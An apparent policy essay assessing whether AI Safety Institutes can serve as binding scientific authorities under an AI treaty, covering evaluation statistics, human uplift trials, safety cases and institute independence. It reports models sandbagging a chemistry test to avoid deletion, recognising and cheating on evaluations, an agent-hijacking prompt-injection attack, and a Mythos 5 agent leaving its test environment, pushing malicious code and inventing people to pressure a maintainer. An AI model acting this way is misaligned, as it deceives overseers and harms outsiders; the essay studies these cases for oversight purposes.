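Evaluations would probably provide most of the evidence, because they are fairly quick and developers already run them. The strength of that evidence depends partly on the number of tests. If testers send a model 520 dangerous requests and it refuses every one, they can be 95 percent confident that it would comply with fewer than about 0.6 percent of similar requests. That limit is low enough for rude jokes but not for instructions on making a weapon, because a service that received a million such requests could still answer nearly 6,000 of them.

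The testers would need about three million refusals in a row to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that, for rare harms, tests are roughly a thousand times too small to certify a model. For a harm that occurs one percent of the time, a run of 520 prompts without a failure provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. For much rarer harms, one reproducible failure provides more evidence than a run without failures.

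These calculations assume that the test requests resemble real ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores barely changed. Some safeguards have also failed when people rephrased a harmful request in the past tense.

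### Models that recognise a test

A more troubling problem is that a model may behave well because it has recognised the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. A model's score was how often it would rank a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

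Li and colleagues measured only whether models can spot a test when asked. A model might never consider the question unprompted, or might notice and behave as usual. But at least one model has acted on what it read in a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test containing a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a failing set. A scientific authority that saw only the score would have concluded that the model knew little chemistry.

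In 2026 this problem stopped an outside assessment. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was probably in a test. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of how well the model's aims matched its developer's, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Under the conditional treaty, the institute in such a case would be neither convinced that the model was safe nor able to show that it was dangerous.

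Other results are less alarming. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' mentions of being tested have little effect on what the models do. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, found signs that models suspected a test in 19 percent of the hazardous single-step tasks with readable reasoning, and in 6 percent of the longer ones. One model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where refusing might be the right answer, but it still poured the chemical.

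*SayDo* found that suspecting a test had no systematic effect on outcomes overall, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it suspected one and 39 percent of the others. The difference could come from the kind of task that arouses suspicion, but if the suspicion itself caused it, the tests would make the model look safer than it is.

Deep access offers a partial remedy. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. An ordinary chat window doesn't give the access needed to do this. Li and colleagues also recommend publishing each test's results with a score for how easily models recognise the test. A scientific authority could then give less weight to a good result on a test that models easily recognise.

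### Trials with people

A human trial avoids much of this difficulty because it measures what people achieve with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026), on which Righetti was a senior author, reported the largest public trial of this kind.

The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous biology requests switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a protocol or showed them how to use the equipment, and the staff who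 assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69 percent, compared with 55 percent), but the difference was not quite statistically significant. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

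This result supports only limited conclusions. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their later analysis, which pooled the tasks, estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered the participants slightly or more than doubled their chances. The trial also tested beginners using models from mid-2025, so it cannot show what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

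The risk finding from the same trial result would depend on the treaty's wording. An authority looking for evidence of dangerous capability would probably clear the models, since the main comparison found no significant effect, although that would not prove the models safe. If the treaty instead barred AI from more than doubling a beginner's chance of success, the best estimate would fall within the limit but the top of the range would exceed it, so the developer would have failed to show with 95 percent confidence that it complied.

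The other difficulty is that laboratory trials take a long time. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that a trial it had supported gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models exist by the time such studies end. A scientific authority with 30 days to examine a new model would not have time for a trial, so it would have to rely on trials of earlier models and judge how much the new one had improved.

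### Safety cases and audits

A safety case can bring all this evidence together, but its conclusion is only as well supported as its weakest premise. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, concluding that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. The company argued that a model would need both stealth on par with top humans and an understanding of its own situation to do this, and that tests showed Gemini did not have both.

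Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining a DeepMind safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the document as unusually open about its reasoning but identifies serious gaps. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to adopt their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. It did not specify whether "internal deployment" meant use by a small team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also had no clear account of what would make its conclusion out of date.

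The reviewers also rejected a central premise, that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had hidden anything. A model with access to the same kind of system might do similar damage without being stealthy. Even if Google's test results are all accurate, the conclusion does not follow.

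The review took about four person-months, so an authority with a 30-day deadline would need roughly four full-time people for each safety case of this length. A government can afford that. If the treaty defined harm and deployment in advance, reviewers could spend their time on the argument.

The methods for auditing security and governance are firmer, because inspectors in other dangerous industries have used them for decades. An auditor can check who can copy the model's weights, whether alarms work, and whether a worried engineer can reach someone with the power to stop a launch. At nuclear sites, the IAEA reviews documents and interviews staff to judge whether they put safety first. A model that recognises when it is being tested cannot distort the results of these audits. But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, so the audits can support a finding only alongside direct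 evidence about the model.

### What a flag means when most models are safe

Even a fairly accurate test will produce many false alarms if dangerous models are uncommon. Suppose scientific authorities test 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. If the tests catch 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 percent of the others, they will correctly flag 40 models and raise 95 false alarms. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

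| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Cleared | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged models, or about 30 percent, are dangerous. If a flag automatically stops development, governments will halt 95 harmless projects to stop 40 dangerous ones. They will also clear 10 dangerous models, whose developers can then cite an official finding in their favour.

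Stopping every flagged model would catch 40 dangerous models and needlessly stop 95 others, which is worthwhile if the average dangerous model would do more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a needless stop. A model that could help cause an epidemic easily exceeds that threshold. But if the harm were more than about 85 times as great, it would be worth stopping the 865 cleared models too, because the harm from the 10 dangerous ones would outweigh the 855 needless stops, so passing a test this weak could not justify a permit.

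A second test of the flagged models can reduce false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it will flag 32 of the 40 dangerous models again but only about 10 of the 95 harmless ones. More than three-quarters of the models flagged twice would then be dangerous. However, the second test would also clear eight dangerous models that the first had flagged, bringing the total missed to 18. The errors might also not be independent, because a model that detected the first test could detect the second.

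Authorities could also make the first test stricter. A test that caught 96 percent of dangerous models but wrongly flagged 30 percent of the rest would miss only two dangerous models, but it would stop 285 harmless projects. The choice depends on how governments weigh a delayed product against a possible disaster, which testers cannot settle on technical grounds alone, so the treaty should set the balance before anyone applies for a permit.

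In the original example, a sensible rule would have a flag trigger a short pause, during which testers with deeper access would try to reproduce the failure by a different method. The permit would stay blocked unless the testers could explain the failure or the developer fixed it. The treaty should also limit repeat applications, because a dangerous model with a 20 percent chance of passing each time would have about a 49 percent chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts.

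The proportion of dangerous models matters as much as the quality of the test. If only five of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the original tests would catch four and wrongly flag about 100, so about 4 percent of flagged models would be dangerous. A compute threshold helps by excluding most of the harmless models before testing. It might leave few models to test. With 20 a year and the original error rates, the authorities would flag two or three a year and clear a dangerous one about once every five years.

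### Is evaluation too immature to carry legal weight?

The obvious objection is that governments should not stop companies based on tests that the testers themselves distrust. The *2026 Singapore Consensus*, an agenda drawn up by AI researchers from several countries, describes AI evaluation as an immature field. Anthropic reported that because its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that those tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. A government lawyer would have difficulty persuading a judge that a model is dangerous if the company that built it cannot tell.

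The evidence on models escaping human control is also thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found support for some of the model properties that would make escape possible and mixed results for others. It cites critics who compare research on scheming AI with the ape language studies of the 1970s and warn against reading human-like strategy into a model's behaviour. If these critics are right, a tester could overinterpret a strange transcript, and the resulting binding finding could halt a valuable project.

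Weak tests can also make a model look safer than it is. The same review notes that scores on many safety benchmarks closely track a model's general ability, which lets a developer present a more capable model as a safer one. An official clearance based on such a benchmark might be worse than none, because users and other governments would become less cautious.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that a test can be informative without certifying a model, and that it is more useful to ask which claims the test supports. A written finding could therefore state the harm tested for, the number of attempts, the testers' access and the failure rate they could rule out. A court can examine a claim such as "no failures in 520 attempts", but not "the model is safe".

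Tests would still influence release decisions if they had no legal weight, because developers and governments already rely on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established way to check a developer's own decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. Without a binding finding, the developer alone would interpret much the same evidence, and it gains from a favourable reading. Governments would face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may produce bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed.

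The law can also require stronger evidence for more serious consequences. Congress let officials act on the best available information about bobcat exports, and an AI treaty could do the same. It could allow a brief pause on reasonable suspicion but require a reproduced failure before a longer one. This would address much of the objection about wrongly stopped projects. It would help less with dangerous models that pass, which need monitoring after release.

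Giving the findings legal weight might improve the science. Early drug regulators treated a lack of visible harm in small trials as evidence of safety, until disasters such as thalidomide led to larger trials with methods fixed in advance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues for making the same change in AI testing before a comparable failure. The comparison is imperfect because a drug stays the same throughout its trial, while an AI model may change. A treaty could deal with this by making each finding expire after a fixed period or whenever the developer substantially changes the model. The scientific authority would then have to repeat much of its work several times a year.

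## What AI Safety Institutes can do today

To produce findings that often, a scientific authority would need a secure place in law, a right to see models before release, and enough money, staff and computing power to test them. Some of its staff would need clearance to read secret intelligence. It would also need methods that outsiders can check, and a permit office that has to wait for its findings. The two oldest institutes, in Britain and the United States, each lack some of this.

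The British body is the AI Security Institute, or AISI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Executive Gov's *DOE, NIH, Biohub Sign Pact on Biology Super Intelligence*. By mid-October the American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order gives the new term the meaning that federal law already gave the old one, so the center's field of work is the same.

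### Legal basis and independence

No statute created either institute. AISI is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers asked it to inform policy in Britain and abroad and to supply technical tools for regulation, but they did not make it a regulator. Ministers can change its job without a vote in Parliament, as they did in 2025 when they refocused it on crime and national security.

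A stronger British law is possible but does not look close. On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced plans that included reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology and society, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She told ITPro that even incident reporting was only under consideration (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

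CAISI is in a weaker position, partly because it keeps losing its directors. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, who runs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would take over as acting director.

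The White House has also drawn the center closer. In October, the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a news report summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November, two former officials had said the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

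The move is a poor arrangement for a scientific authority, whose unfavourable findings would have to bind the officials its staff report to. Some people think it could bring the center more attention and money, and they may be right if the center is purely advisory. The illustrative treaty clause bars bodies that promote AI from giving instructions on particular cases, so it would probably require the United States to reverse the move.

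Congress could make the center harder to close by passing the AI Security and Innovation Act. The bill, which a House committee took up in June 2026, would write the center's existing functions into law and commission a study on moving it out of NIST. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to a different department, because the Commerce Department exists to promote growth and may not always want to hear about risks. Even if the bill passed, developers and other agencies could still ignore the center's results.

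### Access to models

Both institutes depend on voluntary agreements to see models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic reached agreements with the American center in 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, giving the center agreements with all five developers that Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counts as the major American labs. By then, the center had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards, and the new agreements allow tests in classified settings.

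AISI has similar agreements, but events in September 2026 showed that they guarantee little. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting AISI test it, although comparable American bodies had been given access. Three weeks later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two GPT-6 models. The White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share them with foreign testers until American officials had examined them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

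AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had received Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI had tested another new model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, before its release.

Access had resumed by 12 October, when Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the only one he named. He was confident that testing would continue but warned that a country relying on other people's technology should be realistic about how long any arrangement will last (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

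Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. It would have much more trouble regulating a model that an American company was still training in Texas or using only among its own staff. A training permit would apply at that stage, so the scientific authority in the developer's home country would matter most. Other countries would depend on American testers much as importers of python skins depend on Malaysia's scientists.

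Developers sometimes have good reasons to stop a test. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity testing of its unreleased models for several weeks in August 2026 after Claude models reached real systems during evaluations, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. That was probably the right choice, but under a permit system the law would have to settle whether time still counts toward the deadline on a finding while the developer withholds the model.

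The developer also decides how deep the access goes. Both institutes have tested models with some of the usual filters switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. Neither has a legal right to inspect a model's weights or train it further, both of which the conditional AI safety treaty would allow.

### Money, staff and computing power

Transformer reports that the center has about $15 million for 2026, of which $10 million came from Congress and the rest is half of a two-year government loan. The Associated Press puts the center's funding at $10 million a year, apparently without the loan. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times the center's and the Associated Press at about eight times, so both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

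Whether that is enough depends on how many models a treaty covers. Suppose 20 models a year each need one finding before training and another before deployment. If each safety case takes as long to review as Google DeepMind's did, roughly four person-months, the reviews would occupy about 13 people full-time, not counting any testing. AISI could probably manage this, since it already had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024. CAISSI would have to divert significant staff from other work.

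Transformer describes the center's technical talent as among the best in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. More funding may come slowly. The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise funding only to $20 million, the most that a House spending rule allows. A draft of a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, but its sponsors had not introduced it by the summer.

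The computing power available to an institute affects its test results. Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, but agents often get further on a problem when they are allowed to work on it for longer. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the usual limits on computation changed both the measured ability of agents and the apparent speed of progress. An institute that stopped its tests early for lack of money could therefore clear a model that a better-funded one would flag.

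The British government promised its institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers. CAISI could borrow machines from other parts of the US federal government, and lawmakers might move it to the Energy Department, partly because of the department's computing arrangements with AI companies. Government machines would meet only part of the institutes' need for computing power, because the most advanced commercial models usually run on their developers' own servers. The treaty should require developers to provide both access to the model and enough computing capacity to test it.

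### Secret results and published methods

Government testers can use intelligence that private auditors cannot access. In 2024, AISI gave this as a main reason for state bodies to test models. For example, an analyst who knows how a particular hostile state breaks into power companies can write a more realistic test than someone working from public reports.

Both institutes can handle such material. CAISI's agreements provide for classified testing. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became AISI's interim director in 2025. A treaty authority could use these arrangements with little change, but a foreign government would have to trust findings without being able to see the evidence.

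Keeping test results public has been harder than protecting secrets. In June 2026 American officials, including the National Cyber Director, told the center to stop publishing its assessments of individual models while they carried out that month's executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also had it remove the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Testing continued inside the government. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

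The center still publishes guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the center's 24 November request for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI increases what people can do. One joint assessment has also come out since the June order. It is a preliminary study of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by both institutes, dated July and available on AISI's website. A scientific authority that can publish its methods but not its results is of limited use to other treaty members, because they could copy its tests but could not find out which models had failed them.

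AISI has been much more open. In April 2024 it released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which anyone can use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, spring 2026) describes a method for testing whether a model behaves as intended and applies it to four models. This openness lets a company or a foreign institute repeat a test and dispute the result. But developers could train their models on published questions, so an authority would have to keep some tests private.

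### What the institutes have found in real models

The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. They examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published their first report on 19 November 2024. Their report on OpenAI's o1 followed on 18 December. Both models were already available to the public when the reports appeared. If these had been permit decisions, outsiders would have seen the scientific findings only after the permits had taken effect.

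Much of the practical value has come from finding flaws that developers can repair. In July 2025 the American center found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. The weaknesses at first seemed useless to an attacker, but the team combined them with a trick that hijacks an AI agent through the material it reads, and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

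OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) rightly presents CAISI's discovery of weaknesses in an OpenAI product as a success for voluntary cooperation. CAISI had seen the product early but found the weaknesses by attacking the released version. Under a permit scheme, the authority would have needed to find them some weeks sooner or reopen a permit it had already supported.

AISI has tested more widely. Its first trends report, published in December 2025, draws on two years of work. AISI's testers got around the safeguards of every system they examined, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly any forbidden request, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from AISI's parent department, also states that models help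 non-experts do laboratory work that used to be beyond them. The inconclusive trial by Hong and colleagues does not support so strong a claim. An authority that refused permits on such grounds would have to publish enough evidence for a developer to contest the refusal.

For its latest hacking tests, AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the tests did not establish whether a model could evade a capable security team. The results would still give a treaty authority firm evidence that both Astra models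 can break into a network like this one.

In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer by an unintended shortcut may look more skilled than it is, so someone has to read the test records as well as the score. AISI has since released software to help people read these records.

### Whether any finding changed a release

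No public evidence shows that a finding by either institute has stopped or delayed a model's release. Developers have fixed flaws that the institutes reported, and may have fixed some of them just before a launch. AISI's advice is mostly private, so it could have affected a decision without outsiders knowing.

The American interventions of June 2026 were the best opportunity for a government test to influence a decision. The center appears to have examined Anthropic's model only days before the government forced it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence on the outcome, which a handful of presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over. It found that the center also had little influence when officials delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. Government tests of the repaired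 safeguards may have helped Fable 5 return.

AISI seems to have more influence at home. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute contributes to the work of regulators and security agencies. The companies' safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that the American center found. But Britain has no office that licenses advanced models, so this influence gives AISI no formal role in licensing. For example, no official had to decide how to respond when AISI reported on 28 September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without instructions more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI had tested the model before release, but the model was already public when the institute reported this finding.

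### The July 2026 test that reached the real internet

An institute that tests dangerous models can cause harm itself. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert.

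AISI ran an exercise 122 times with seven models, in which the agents were supposed to break into a simulated network. It later identified 19 actions outside the test's limits, spread over 10 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. Both choices were common in the field and defensible, since a test that restricts a model may miss what a real attacker could do with it.

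Other failures were harder to excuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. Nobody had instructed it to leave outsiders alone. AISI had no real-time monitoring of the runs, so activity that began on 25 July continued until general security checks caught it three days later. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of internet access with weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Once staff understood what was happening, they shut down every run within an hour.

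AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests and promised three changes. It would restrict internet access and require a reason for granting any, monitor tests live and be able to block actions, and design each test on the assumption that a model may go beyond its task. The third change also meant checking that the task can be solved as intended. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had made all three changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing.

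By August, AISI had also scanned around 40,000 records of past evaluations for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In October, AISI (2026) returned to the incident and set the standard that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This standard is sensible but demanding, because the models under test are getting better at finding gaps in test environments.

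Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers still treat its conduct in these cases as important evidence of a fault. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any bad result by pointing out that the model thought it was only a test.

The pause lasted about nine weeks. Under a treaty that followed the CITES rule that no permit is issued until the scientists report, a similar pause could have held up every model that needed a cyber finding. Each country would need a backup, such as an agreement to use another institute's test systems, and someone else to inspect the scientific authority's own laboratories. AISI intended to bring in METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, for a review. That review was voluntary, and the two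 were still settling its scope when AISI published its report.

On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency published ten practices for preventing and handling such incidents. The agencies advise testers to start or resume testing only when senior leaders accept the level of risk, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that following the practices and sharing incident details with CAISSI are both voluntary. A treaty could make both compulsory for anyone who tests a covered model, including the scientific authority.

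### Institutes elsewhere

Most other governments with an institute have built a smaller one. Governments announced or gave the figures below in the year shown, so some will have changed since.

| Place | Body | Announced money or staff | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Office, part of the European Commission | More than 125 staff (2025) | Can demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and impose fines |
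| Japan | AI Safety Institute, at a state agency for information technology | About 30 staff (2025) | None |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, at a state electronics research institute | About 30 staff planned at launch (2024) | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the AI law |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, at a university research centre | S$50 million for the centre (2022) | None |
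| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, under the industry ministry | C$50 million over five years (2024) | None |
| France | INESIA, a network of existing public bodies | No new legal entity (2025) | None of its own |
| India | AI Safety Institute, a network of universities and other partners under the IT ministry | Shares the budget of a national AI programme (2025) | None |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, in the industry department | A$29.9 million (2025) | None |

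The EU stands out because its AI Office has a legal right to access models, so the Office could get the access that AISI has the most trouble obtaining. European regulators were in talks with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2026, after the hacking incidents. The Office is also the natural choice for the EU's management authority, but if the same staff tested models and issued permits, the EU would lose the separation between scientific and management roles that CITES is meant to provide. The EU could give the testing to a separate unit, or to the panel of independent scientists that already advises the Office.

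South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute, which goes further on legal status than Britain or the United States has. Canada's funding averages C$10 million a year, about half of what the American center has. That could pay for good research and a few tests, but is unlikely to cover a complete finding on every large model that Canadians use.

France and India have a different difficulty because their institutes are networks of laboratories. A network can draw on many laboratories without hiring anyone, but somebody has to sign the risk finding and defend it when a company appeals. CITES permits several scientific authorities in one country, so each laboratory could take a subject, as Kew does with plants in Britain, and the network's coordinator would combine their conclusions.

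A small institute may do best by specialising and using other institutes' work for the rest. Australia has started this way by agreeing with AISI in May 2026 to work together on good testing practice and share research findings. How far one country could rely on another's conclusions depends on the rules for checking them.

### China's institutions

China has no single body like AISI. In early 2025, leading Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as the country's counterpart to the AI Safety Institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The association gives foreign governments a point of contact, but it appears to have little testing capacity of its own and no power over developers.

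China would more likely choose one of the members as its scientific authority. The most obvious candidate is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute that has long tested telecommunications equipment and already runs safety tests on AI models. But it belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which is also charged with developing the AI industry. A treaty with a strict separation rule would require China to move the academy or shield its findings from the ministry.

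The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published research much closer to what a risk finding requires, including evaluations of whether leading models could assist with biological weapons or hacking. Because it also develops models, it could hardly judge a competitor's application, let alone its own, but it could supply methods and train staff for another body.

The Cyberspace Administration, the most likely management authority, would then receive advice from outside its own ranks, which would formally satisfy the CITES system. It is much less certain that the scientists could in practice refuse a model that senior officials wanted, and a treaty cannot ensure that they could by asking a country to name an institute. The same doubt now applies to the United States, where the president's staff have been supervising the testers.

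Foreign institutes can check some Chinese models without permission, because many Chinese developers publish the weights. The British and American study of Kimi K3 found that the model trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Such checks are useful, but institutes can do them this way only after the weights are released.

### Which tasks the institutes can take on

The British and American institutes already do much of the laboratory work. They test models for dangerous abilities before release if the developer agrees, look for ways around safeguards, and develop methods that other testers can use. They can keep secrets and have advised ministers. AISI has also shown that it can stop a dangerous test, admit what went wrong and rebuild its systems, though it learned some of this from an avoidable accident.

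New laws could give AI Safety Institutes most of the formal powers and protections they lack. Parliament or Congress could give testers a right to see models, including those a company uses only internally, and make permits depend on the testers' written findings. Legislation could also fix the director's term, protect the budget and prevent officials from suppressing a result without a stated security reason. It could require developers to submit safety cases, but reviewing them all would require a larger staff, which would take time to build even with a new law.

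Some tasks are beyond every institute, whatever its legal powers. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests can establish the minimum a model is capable of, but not the maximum. A model that fails a test may later succeed with a better prompt, better tools or more time. No institute can yet reliably estimate the chance of a rare disaster, or be sure that a model will behave in use as it did in a test.

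The hardest risk finding to make would be the one before training, because there is no model to examine yet. Scientists could compare the plan with earlier models, check how well the developer protects its model weights, and set points at which training must stop for tests. For now, a risk finding on a training plan would mostly be a judgement about the developer's precautions.

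## Whether AI Safety Institutes should be the scientific authority

A government joining an AI treaty could make its AI Safety Institute the scientific authority, choose another body, or divide the work among several. The best reason to choose the institute is that few other places have people who can do the job. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power is in private hands and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Despite that competition, Britain's AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The hiring took almost three years. A new body would have to start again in the same small market, and would probably recruit many of its first testers from the institute.

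The institutes also work with developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and that several other countries' institutes use its testing software. When American officials stopped the US center's public reports in June 2026, OpenAI and other companies argued for preserving the center's power, according to Hindustan Times. A company may also favour a tester that cannot stop it, so this support does not prove that the center's work is good.

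### Whether a binding role would end cooperation

Developers may have been open with the institutes because the institutes are not regulators. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes how AISI gives its findings to the developer, which can then strengthen its safeguards before release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that in September 2026 AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, credited "trusted relationships" for the institute's ability to test important new models. If the institutes could also block permits, a developer's lawyers might tell its engineers not to volunteer information.

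American aviation shows that this worry is reasonable. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which cannot punish them. Many would not have reported them to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can take away their licences.

But staying weak did not protect AISI's access. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI, and a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days before access returned. A month earlier, Britain's AI minister had said that no other country outside the United States could test almost every leading Western model (International Business Times UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*).

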